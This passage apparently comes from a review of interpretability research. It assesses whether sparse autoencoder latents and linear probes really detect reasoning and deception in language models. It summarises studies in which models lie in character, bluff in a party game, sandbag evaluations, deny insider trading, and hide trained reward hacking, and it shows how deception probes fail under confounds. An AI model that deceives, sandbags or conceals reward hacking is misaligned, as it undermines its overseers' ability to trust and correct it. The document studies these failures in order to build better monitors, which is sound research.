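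A small steering experiment by Ma and colleagues adds little evidence. They steered Gemma-3-12B with each of its top three latents, at twice the latent's highest activation on reasoning text. Accuracy on competition maths problems was 26.7% without steering, and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three latents. On multiple-choice science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Several of these drops are large, although Ma and colleagues call the changes minimal in their abstract. Two of the science scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the steering was strong enough to disrupt the model's output in general. Steering with a random direction of the same size would help check this.

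Ablation results can also change when prompts are reworded. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied latents for people's names in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must identify who receives an object. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the latents still fired in much the same way, but their effect on the answer fell substantially. Interventions therefore need to be tested on as many kinds of prompt as detectors do.

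### Whether the definition is too strict

Ma and colleagues call a latent a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three conditions. It must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on other text just because it contains phrases typical of reasoning. And it must remain stable when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the reasoning.

These conditions are sensible for anyone who wants to use the latent to detect reasoning, since a monitor that fails whenever a model avoids the word "wait" is of little use. But the experiment applies them very harshly. Three successes in up to 50 attempts of each kind are enough to reject a latent, and the attempts are designed to make it fail. A good linear probe might well fail the same test, so it would be useful to run the search on one, or on a latent whose meaning nobody disputes. Measuring how often the latent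 fails on paraphrases written without knowledge of it would also be more informative than showing that some failures exist.

Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. The text about ironing is a first-person plan with an aim and a sequence of steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) count planning as a type of reasoning in *Beyond Token Scale*, so by their definition the latent arguably fired correctly. Some paraphrases also seem to have lost the reasoning. In one original text, the writer considers which areas of AI research are getting the most attention before answering a question. The paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing quickly, so a latent that tracked reasoning should be inactive there.

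There may also be no single latent for reasoning in general, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread across many latents or mixed with cues in one. Their results argue strongly against calling a latent "reasoning" just because it fires more on reasoning texts, but they are much weaker evidence about whether SAEs capture anything to do with reasoning.

### Precision and recall on independent labels

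Counterexamples show that a latent can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary text. To measure that, people need to label texts for the concept without looking at the latent. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches each labelled concept to the latent with the highest F1 score. With tens of thousands of latents, the best match on one sample will be partly due to luck, so the final score should come from texts that were not used to choose the latent.

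Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test texts. Suppose a latent fires on 80% of texts with the concept and on 5% of texts without it. If half of the test texts contain the concept, the latent's precision is 94%. If 1% do, which may be closer to real use, its precision is 14%.

The labels themselves can be confounded with surface properties of the text, and an easy way to check is to train a classifier on those properties alone. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) labelled solutions as good or bad reasoning according to the reward they had earned in training. Some latents in an SAE trained on these solutions separated the two groups. But a classifier that used only the words and phrases in the text had an AUROC of 0.75 on new solutions. Another that used only the length, whether the reasoning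 section was closed and whether there was a boxed final answer averaged 0.70. Of the good solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. Nagilla and colleagues concluded that the latents mostly tracked whether a solution was complete, though the study was small, with one run per experiment. If surface properties predict the labels about as well as a latent does, the latent's score is not evidence that it tracks anything beyond those properties.

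### Patterns in the misses

An overall recall figure can hide a latent's dependence on the companion. Suppose 80% of the texts with the concept also contain its companion, and the latent fires on 95% of those but only 20% of the rest. Overall recall is 80%, but it falls to 35% if the companion later appears in only 20% of texts with the concept. Computing recall separately for texts with and without each suspected companion exposes this dependence, and reading the missed texts can reveal companions that nobody suspected. The absorption rate measures one cause of such misses.

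Labels are expensive, so Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model do part of this work. Given 15 excerpts that activated a latent, the model wrote ten new ones like them. A latent's *sensitivity* is the share of new excerpts on which it fires. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents tested had high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new excerpts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters compared 62 of the new excerpts that failed to activate a latent with excerpts that had activated it, and judged 79% to be indistinguishable. The figure for real activating excerpts was 83%.

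Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, including Matryoshka SAEs. It was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. These averages cover only fairly common latents that also fire on short excerpts. At the largest width, this restriction excluded 79% of the sampled latents.

A low score is a clear warning, but a high score doesn't establish that the latent has good recall for a concept, because the new excerpts resemble those that already activate it. If a "deception" latent fires only on lies told in character, the language model will write more lies told in character, and the latent will fire on them.

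### Data in which the companion is absent or reversed

The four balanced groups described earlier for probes, with every combination of concept and companion, work for latents too. Reversing the correlation makes the test harder still. Suppose the companion is usually present in 90% of the texts with the concept and 10% of those without it. Balanced data has it in half of each, and reversed data swaps the two figures. A latent that responds only to one of the two, or equally to both, then has these AUROCs:

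| What the latent responds to | Usual data | Balanced data | Reversed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The companion | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| The sum of both | 0.995 | 0.875 | 0.595 |

The merged latent in the last row is almost perfect on the usual data, and many people would still accept it after testing it on balanced data. Reversed data shows the problem much more clearly. The next section describes the same test for probes meant to detect truth.

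When real examples without the companion are rare, researchers have to create them. Wang and colleagues did this for five types of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (revising an earlier choice after hitting an obstacle). For each type, they chose a latent using one set of passages and fixed its threshold. A language model then rewrote other passages into two versions, one that kept the reasoning without the usual cue words and one that kept cue words without the reasoning.

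The SAEs were trained on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. On passages with backtracking but no cue words, the latents from two ordinary SAEs, which process one token at a time, fired less than 5% of the time. A latent from an SAE trained on activations averaged over 32 to 512 tokens fired on 66% of these passages. This suggests that the model has information about backtracking that doesn't depend on "wait", and that SAE latents miss it partly because of how SAEs are usually trained.

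The comparison favours the new design, however, because the rewriting instructions targeted words that activated the ordinary SAEs' latents but not the new SAE's own trigger words. Wang and colleagues also average how often the latents fire without cue words and how often they stay inactive when only cue words are present, across the five types of reasoning. A latent that never fires would score 50% on this average. One ordinary SAE scored 46.6% and the other 25.9%. Three SAEs that combined averaging with predicting a neighbouring passage did somewhat better, scoring 59% to 64%.

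Rewritten passages can also differ from the text the SAE was trained on. Dorrell's check for nested latents can help detect this.

### Retraining with other random seeds

A latent may pass all of these tests and still not appear in an SAE trained with a different random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and decoder column both matched the same latent in the other SAE, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared in an SAE with about 33,000 latents for Pythia-160M, and 30% in one with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. Some of the unshared latents had clear, accurate descriptions, so a latent that is easy to interpret may not reappear with another seed.

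Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They matched latents by decoder column alone, with the same threshold of 0.7. A latent was stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. They also compared different designs:

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
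|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

Allowing more latents to be active (a higher L0) made TopK SAEs less stable, as Paulo and Belrose had also found. But a higher L0 also reduces absorption and often merging. Longer training improved stability, though about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

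The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones and had less effect on the model's predictions. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. But they were not just noise, because taken together, the unstable latents in different SAEs covered nearly the same part of activation space and only divided it up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The model may therefore still represent a concept even if the latent for it disappears when an SAE is trained with a new seed.

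Stability is also a useful check on descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, some latents still had descriptions with high scores, but hardly any of those latents were stable.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends that researchers report stability, meaning whether a latent reappears across training runs, alongside reconstruction error. Stability cannot replace the tests on labelled data, because a latent for the word "wait" could easily reappear in every run. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein model, found no rank correlation between a latent's stability and its precision as a detector of an amino acid, although 50% of the purest detectors were stable, compared with 17% of the rest.

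How much a new seed matters depends on the claim. A latent found in only one SAE can still be a good detector for people who keep using that SAE. A claim that the *model* has a feature for the concept needs the whole procedure repeated on several SAEs, from choosing the latent to testing it on reversed data. Comparing how the chosen latents behave on the same test texts is safer than relying on a cosine similarity of 0.7, which a fully absorbing latent can also reach.

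## Training a deception probe that does not track something else

A probe trained to detect deception may instead respond to false statements, role-play, fiction, disobedience or the topic of lying, because most training sets contain few examples that separate these from deception. There are more of these confounds than there are stock phrases that usually accompany reasoning, and they are harder to remove.

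### What the probe has to separate

The following cases show how the concepts can come apart:

| Case | The statement is false | The model knows it is false | The aim is to mislead someone | The answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake | Yes | No | No | No |
| A trading bot denies having acted on a secret tip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |
| A villain's line in a story the user asked for | Yes | Yes | No | No |
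| A reply in a game of "wrong answers only" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A true answer after an instruction to lie | No | No | No | Yes |
| An answer that leaves out the one fact that matters | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| An accurate article about fraud | No | No | No | No |

Most of this literature defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Deception also includes misleading omissions, and it requires an aim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome.

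Developers train chat models to be honest and to follow instructions, so their false answers are usually unlikely and often disobey instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared true answers that a model gave as an ordinary assistant with false answers that it gave in character. The true answer had the higher likelihood in 83% of pairs.

Researchers who need thousands of lies can't wait for a model to produce them unprompted, so they tell it to lie or give it a character with a reason to lie. Their false examples therefore come with an instruction or role that the true examples lack.

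### Why the labels are disputed

Researchers often can't tell which examples are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or not.

Apparent deception may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably carrying out a trained response, not trying to make Alice believe anything. Researchers can test this by changing what Alice seems to know and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too.

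It can also be unclear whether a model is deceiving or role-playing. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false reassurance, but it added descriptions of its posture and voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

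A prompt can also change what a model believes, as far as anyone can tell from its behaviour. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept saying so under ordinary questioning, whereas it almost always dropped its MASK personas when asked to stop role-playing. If Gemini now believes that it is Qwen, it isn't lying when it says so.

Training a model to lie doesn't settle whether a probe tracks deception, because the model may not hold the beliefs it supposedly lies about. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adds evidence for this concern.

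A common workaround is to look for known falsehoods instead of intentions, but researchers must still decide whether falsehoods told in role-play count as lies. Von Klinski and colleagues call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant, even if it fits the character the model is playing. They reason that the user receives the same false information either way.

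In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make the opposite choice for one dataset. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements, and a *true* statement counts as the lie. A probe that ranked statements perfectly by their truth would have an AUROC of 0 on that dataset. Better training data can't make one probe satisfy both definitions, so a score means little unless researchers report which definition they used.

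### The probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues

Much later work builds on the probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one of these probes on instructed pairs. In each pair, the same true statement, such as one about the blue whale, appears once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so that at every token used for training the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. Only the instruction differs between the two classes, and because every statement is true, the training set contains no lies.

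They trained another probe on short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

The instructed-pairs probe did surprisingly well on very different tests. In one, a model plays a trading bot that has made an illegal trade and must report to its manager. In another, a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation (sandbagging). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC above 0.96 on datasets like these. However, Cooney and colleagues note that other researchers found that such probes performed poorly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

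Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also acknowledged that their probes can detect the topic of deception rather than deception itself, as Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper about standards of evidence. Gupta and colleagues tested both probes on deceptive-sounding text that they considered honest. Sarcasm, "wrong answers only" and an actor's rehearsal of a deceptive line produced false alarms on 87% to 100% of examples, while translations and paraphrases of deceptive lines produced them on less than 36%. On answers in the voice of a medieval peasant, the role-play probe raised false alarms 96% of the time and the instructed-pairs probe only 4%.

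Some of these alarms are errors only under one definition of deception. A sarcastic claim that nobody has heard of the Mona Lisa is false and contradicts what the model learned in training, so a detector of known falsehoods should respond to it. The rehearsals are better evidence of a problem, since the model is only repeating the user's line. The topic of deception probably doesn't fully explain those alarms, because paraphrases of similar lines caused far fewer. But the model also surrounded its paraphrases with explanations, which may have lowered the average score.

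### Putting both answers under one persona prompt

Von Klinski and colleagues built a dataset to test whether probes flag falsehoods told in character. It has 15 personas whose views contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Each persona has roughly 100 yes-or-no questions, 1,486 in total. Three models (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once in character, giving 8,916 responses. The researchers kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as an assistant and incorrectly in character.

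Eight earlier probes were tested, one of them in two versions, and most had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama. But every false answer in these data follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a detector that responded only to the system prompt would have an AUROC of 1.

To remove this shortcut, the researchers put both answers after the persona's prompt. For example, after a prompt that makes the model a conspiracy theorist, the answer in one copy of the conversation is that the 1969 Moon landing was faked, and in the other that it was real. Everything before the answer is identical, so the prompt no longer predicts the label. This also reverses two of the usual correlations, because the true answer is now out of character and less likely.

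Several probes did much worse on this version. One of them, designed by Cooney and colleagues, reads the model's activations as it replies to the question "Did you lie?" after each answer. Its AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually ranked the false answer as more honest.

The drop isn't explained by inserted text alone. The researchers also placed both answers under the *assistant* prompt, where the false answer is the one the model wouldn't naturally write, and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991.

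### Reversing likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues then tested three possible confounders separately, using datasets in which the confounder always points the opposite way from truth.

- **Likelihood:** The model takes part in a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, and nearly all its earlier answers in the conversation are wrong. The false answer to the next question is then always the more likely one.
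- **Persona belief:** The system prompt asks the model to play Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt adds that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora's view. The true answer contradicts the persona's belief but doesn't break an instruction.
- **Compliance:** The system prompt requires a number in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]", so only the false answer follows the rule.

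These are the results on Llama 3.3 70B for the new probe and six of the earlier ones:

| Training data of the probe | Personas, separate prompts | Personas, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed pairs (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" with yes or no (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
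| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (Cundy) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus forced-opposite answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39 on the compliance test. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe scored 0.956 but did far worse than chance on the ordinary persona data.

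A probe can score near zero on the compliance test and still contain information about truth. Suppose its reading rises by *a* when an answer is true and by *b* when the answer complies with instructions. On ordinary data, where true answers usually comply, true and false answers differ by *a* + *b*. On the compliance test they differ by *a* − *b*, so the probe ranks every false answer above every true one if *b* is larger than *a*.

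Earlier work showed signs of this confounder. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements correctly or incorrectly. According to Ying and colleagues, the probes tracked the answer the instruction called for rather than whether the statement was true.

But compliance doesn't fully explain the persona results. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt had the worst compliance score, 0.032, yet it barely changed when both answers shared a persona prompt. A model may represent breaking a rule about brackets quite differently from stepping out of character.

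### Training on forced-opposite answers

The new probe learns from true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. A third of its training examples are *forced-opposite* questions. In one, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both answers, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive.

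In a third of the examples, answering honestly means disobeying the user. The honest answer is also very unlikely in these examples, since the models gave the false answer more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability. In the other two thirds, the true statement complies with the user's request. A probe that tracked only compliance would therefore be wrong on a third of the training set.

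Von Klinski and colleagues also measured how much each change to the probe contributed. A version trained on plain statements, without a chat format, scored 0.607 when both answers shared the persona prompt. Reading the activation at the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of at the statement's last word, raised the score to 0.898. Adding the chat format made little difference. Adding the forced-opposite examples then raised the persona score to 0.976 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. The choice of token therefore accounts for most of the improvement on personas, while the forced-opposite examples account for nearly all the improvement on compliance.

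The perfect scores on the confounder tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers designed the training data with these confounders in mind. In the likelihood test, the prompt states the correct answer, so a probe could pass by checking whether the reply matches it. The persona result is stronger evidence because the training data contain no personas.

The new probe did worst on fictional characters. With the shared prompt, its AUROC for the wizard was 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that the models were trained on so much text about the characters' worlds that facts about those worlds have become entangled with facts about the real one.

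The results for Gemma 4 suggest that other confounders remain. On this model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests, but only 0.171 when both answers shared a persona prompt. Something other than the three tested confounders must have caused the low score, and nobody has identified it yet. The new probe averaged at least 0.900 across the personas for every model, but an unidentified confounder could also affect it in untested situations.

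### Different types of deception

Natarajan and colleagues suspected that one probe can't cover every type of deception. They trained 2,000 probes in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, varying the instructions, facts, layer and tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%.

They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffs, evasion and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe trained with the original wording had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

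That last figure overestimates real performance because the researchers used the test results to choose the probe. But luck alone doesn't explain it. The best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. In artificial datasets with a known type of deception, the matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with 3 expected by chance.

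Probes for six of the 16 types of deception, including evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, gave very similar scores to the same examples, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. The 16 types therefore don't correspond to 16 separate concepts in the model.

Some of the differences between deception types may also be due to confounding. On one part of MASK, the original probe scored 0.374, which is worse than chance. In one example, a Boeing spokesperson is instructed to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer about a known fault as deceptive. A probe that tracks compliance would make this mistake. The probe trained on "overt lie" instructions got this case right, and Natarajan and colleagues suggest that it relies more on whether the stated facts are correct. If so, it performed better partly because it relied less on compliance, and not only because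 it matched the type of deception.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

The lies that matter most in practice are those a model tells without being instructed to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared these with instructed lies in Llama 3.1 70B. In both settings, the prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user asked about that fact. In the instructed setting, the prompt also told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the spontaneous setting, the prompt instead added only an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether the response was deceptive.

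| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.981 |

The asymmetry probably arises because the instruction reveals the label in the instructed data. A probe can learn to detect the instruction, which doesn't help when the deception is spontaneous. A probe trained on spontaneous deception has to rely on other features, which instructed lies seem to share. Luikham suggests a related explanation, that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, and adds that noisier labels may have made the probe less dependent on features of one setting.

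Transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception was much worse for classifying the type of deception. Among spontaneous responses, a classifier trained on instructed examples correctly labelled 99.5% of the honest ones, but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. For each type, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, far above the 0.01 expected by chance but well below the 1 that identical directions would have.

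The results, which come from a single model, suggest that instructed lies are a poor substitute for spontaneous ones in training data. Every prompt stated the relevant fact, so a probe that only compared the response with the prompt could also transfer from one setting to the other. The transfer therefore doesn't establish that the two kinds of deception share a concept.

### Whether there is a single concept to isolate

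An optimistic interpretation of these results is that models represent deception in a general way, and probes miss it because of badly chosen data. Yoo and Skapars (2026) provide some support for this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. Their probe for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on role-play, scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then found the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, and restricted the probe to between 8 and 15 of them. The restricted probe still learned its weights only from role-play, but its score rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the second insider-trading test and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

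The role-play activations therefore contained some directions that transfer and others that don't. But Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples of the new deception to find the useful directions. They also gave a language model examples of each direction and asked it to predict which would generalise. This closed 78% of the gap on the harder insider-trading test, but only 25% on sandbagging.

"Deception" may be a human category with no single counterpart inside the model. Smith and colleagues compare it to discovered attacks in chess, in which one piece moves out of the way of another piece's attack. A chess program can play these often without having a component for them, because each one can emerge separately from its search for a good move. If deception arises from general planning in the same way, a probe might work on every type of deception in its training set and still miss a new one.

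Ying and colleagues' results seem to fit both readings. They trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, and did no better on the dataset where true statements count as lies. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, and Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions for truthfulness exist alongside specific ones.

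A probe can succeed on all the datasets together without finding anything they share. Suppose two kinds of lie have perpendicular directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$. A probe along $d_1$ is useless for the second kind, but a probe along $d_1 + d_2$ detects both, even though they have nothing in common. It would still miss a third kind whose direction is perpendicular to both. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility because steering with a general direction made a model slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while most of the specific directions made it slightly better. Their combined probe can't simply be tracking whether statements are true, since one of its datasets reverses the truth labels.

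A better test is to leave one type of deception out of the training data, reverse the known confounders in the test data, and repeat this for each type. The persona experiment comes closest to this, because the new probe's training data contained no falsehoods told in character. The optimistic reading therefore looks more plausible for statements that contradict what a model says as an ordinary assistant, at least for the models tested.

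That conclusion doesn't extend to strategic deception. The persona dataset gives the same label to a harmless line in a story and a deliberate attempt to mislead, so a perfect score on it doesn't show whether a probe can separate them. Testing that would take examples in which the model knowingly says false things, some with an intention to mislead and some without. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can yet label such examples with confidence. Until someone can, a probe that passes all these tests is best described as a detector of statements the model knows are false, and it would miss a model that deceives by leaving something out.

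## Judging whether a sparse autoencoder has isolated deception

An SAE learns its latents without labels, so the confounded examples that mislead deception probes play no part in its training. Someone still has to pick a latent and call it "deception", usually on the basis of a few examples or a description written by a language model. The claim that an SAE has isolated deception can then mean three quite different things:

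1. The latent is more active on deceptive text than on other text.
2. Strengthening or weakening the latent changes how often the model deceives.
3. The latent fires on all deception and on nothing else.

A latent isolates deception only if it tracks deception itself rather than a concept that often accompanies it. A latent for secrecy could easily activate on lies, since secrets and lies often go together. Intervening on it could also reduce lying, because a model that gives up a secret no longer needs to lie about it. Even a latent that does isolate deception may have no effect on whether the model lies, because a latent can detect something that the model doesn't use.

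### What absorption and merging predict

The mechanisms described earlier suggest how an SAE might represent deception, but these are predictions, not findings. Deception is probably rare in the text used to train SAEs, and it usually appears alongside more common concepts. Some kinds of text, such as phishing emails, are always deceptive. A wide SAE is likely to have a latent for phishing emails that absorbs the general concept of deception, so a "deception" latent would not activate on those emails.

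Role-play and secrecy co-occur with deception less consistently. If an SAE has no latent for deception, or allows too few latents to be active at once, it is likely to merge some of the deception direction into its latents for role-play and secrecy.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is playing cards, holds two aces and tells its opponent that it has none.

| What the SAE has learned | Latents that fire on the bluff | Likely mistake |
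|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for deception and card games | Both | None |
| A latent for bluffing at cards that has absorbed deception | The bluffing latent only | "The deception latent is silent, so the model isn't lying" |
| A secrecy latent with some deception merged into it | Secrecy and card games | "The secrecy latent detects lies", although it also fires on plans for a surprise party |
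| Nothing that carries the deception direction | Card games only | "The model has no concept of deception" |

Telling the second row from the fourth requires a check beyond the "deception" latent, such as a linear probe on the raw activations.

None of the studies in this section measured absorption or merging for deception. Their results can fit these predictions but can't confirm them.

### Deception-related latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

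*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes latents in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for secrecy, influence and manipulation, biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and "treacherous turns", in which someone betrays others once it is safe to do so. The texts that activated these latents most strongly were mostly about people and companies. One example for the treacherous-turn latent was about platforms that introduce advertising once they dominate a market. The SAE's training data contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, so these latents probably came from descriptions of human deceit.

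When the researchers steered the model by holding the secrecy latent at five times its highest observed value, it planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. In another test, they asked the model to forget a word. A language model can't do this, but Claude normally claimed that it had. One latent active just before the answer represented internal conflicts and dilemmas, and holding it at twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Steering with a latent for openness and honesty also corrected the false claim, and neither of these two latents was for deception.

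These demonstrations support the second claim for a handful of prompts, and Templeton and colleagues did not go further. They thought it unsurprising that a model trained on many stories of betrayal would have such latents, and did not think finding them should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They also said they had not shown any of the latents to be useful for safety, and that the more interesting question was when the latents activate. They listed messy feature splitting as one possible source of error, but had seen no evidence that it had misled them.

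### Latents labelled "deception" while a model lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used a political party game to study when such latents activate. The model reads a record of five earlier rounds, in which it is secretly the Fascist Leader, and another player then asks which side it is on. An honest answer would probably make the model lose, and the researchers prompt it to play ruthlessly to win. All 38 models tested lied at least once, though some had as few as two trials.

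The researchers then examined Gemma Scope latents, which a language model had labeled. Four latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The first four were also inactive on selected examples of a simulated trader lying to a manager about insider trading.

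Absorption would produce gaps like these, and merging could explain why the secrecy latent was active. But the labels may just describe topics. A latent that fires on articles about politicians' falsehoods wouldn't necessarily fire on a false speech. The secrecy latent may also have fired correctly, because the model did have a secret. A probe on the same activations would help separate these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

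DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 insider-trading prompts and found that the overall pattern of latent activity separated the prompts on which the model traded from those on which it refused. However, the latents that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". Whether the model trades is also a different question from whether it lies, so this result provides little evidence about deception.

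*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* makes a cleaner comparison, using a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. The paper compares 3,573 pairs of responses to the same prompts, with one response in each pair hiding the objective and the other admitting it. Of 65,536 latents, 43 differed significantly between the two kinds of response after a strict statistical correction.

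The note describes two of these latents, and both seem to track phrasing. One fires on stock self-descriptions such as "As an AI language model", and the other on answers that praise the question and then avoid it. Such phrasing can accompany concealment without being concealment, much as the word "wait" can accompany reasoning. The model also read each finished response without the question before it, so it wasn't hiding anything at the time. When the analysis included the whole conversation, the effect disappeared.

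The note's most useful control repeats the analysis on the original Llama model, which was not trained to conceal anything. The latent for praise and avoidance still showed half the difference (0.020 instead of 0.040), so the wording alone accounts for much of its signal. For latent 33404, the difference fell from 0.017 to almost zero. That makes it a better candidate for something the training created, but the author doesn't describe which texts activate it.

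### Steering latents labelled "deception"

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying by steering more than 100 latents in Llama 3.3 70B. They used an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire and a version of the game in which the factions are snails and slugs. The model kept claiming to be a snail even with the deception-related latents at their minimum. By contrast, suppressing a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

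There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie but also made the output much less coherent. Turning up a latent for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions. Turning up a latent for people who fall for trickery could make the model lie on prompts it had answered honestly.

If the deception direction is spread across many narrow latents, as absorption predicts, suppressing one of them should change little. The earlier spelling experiments had the same problem with some words. But a model told to win may also lie because it infers that lying will help it win, without using any deception latent.

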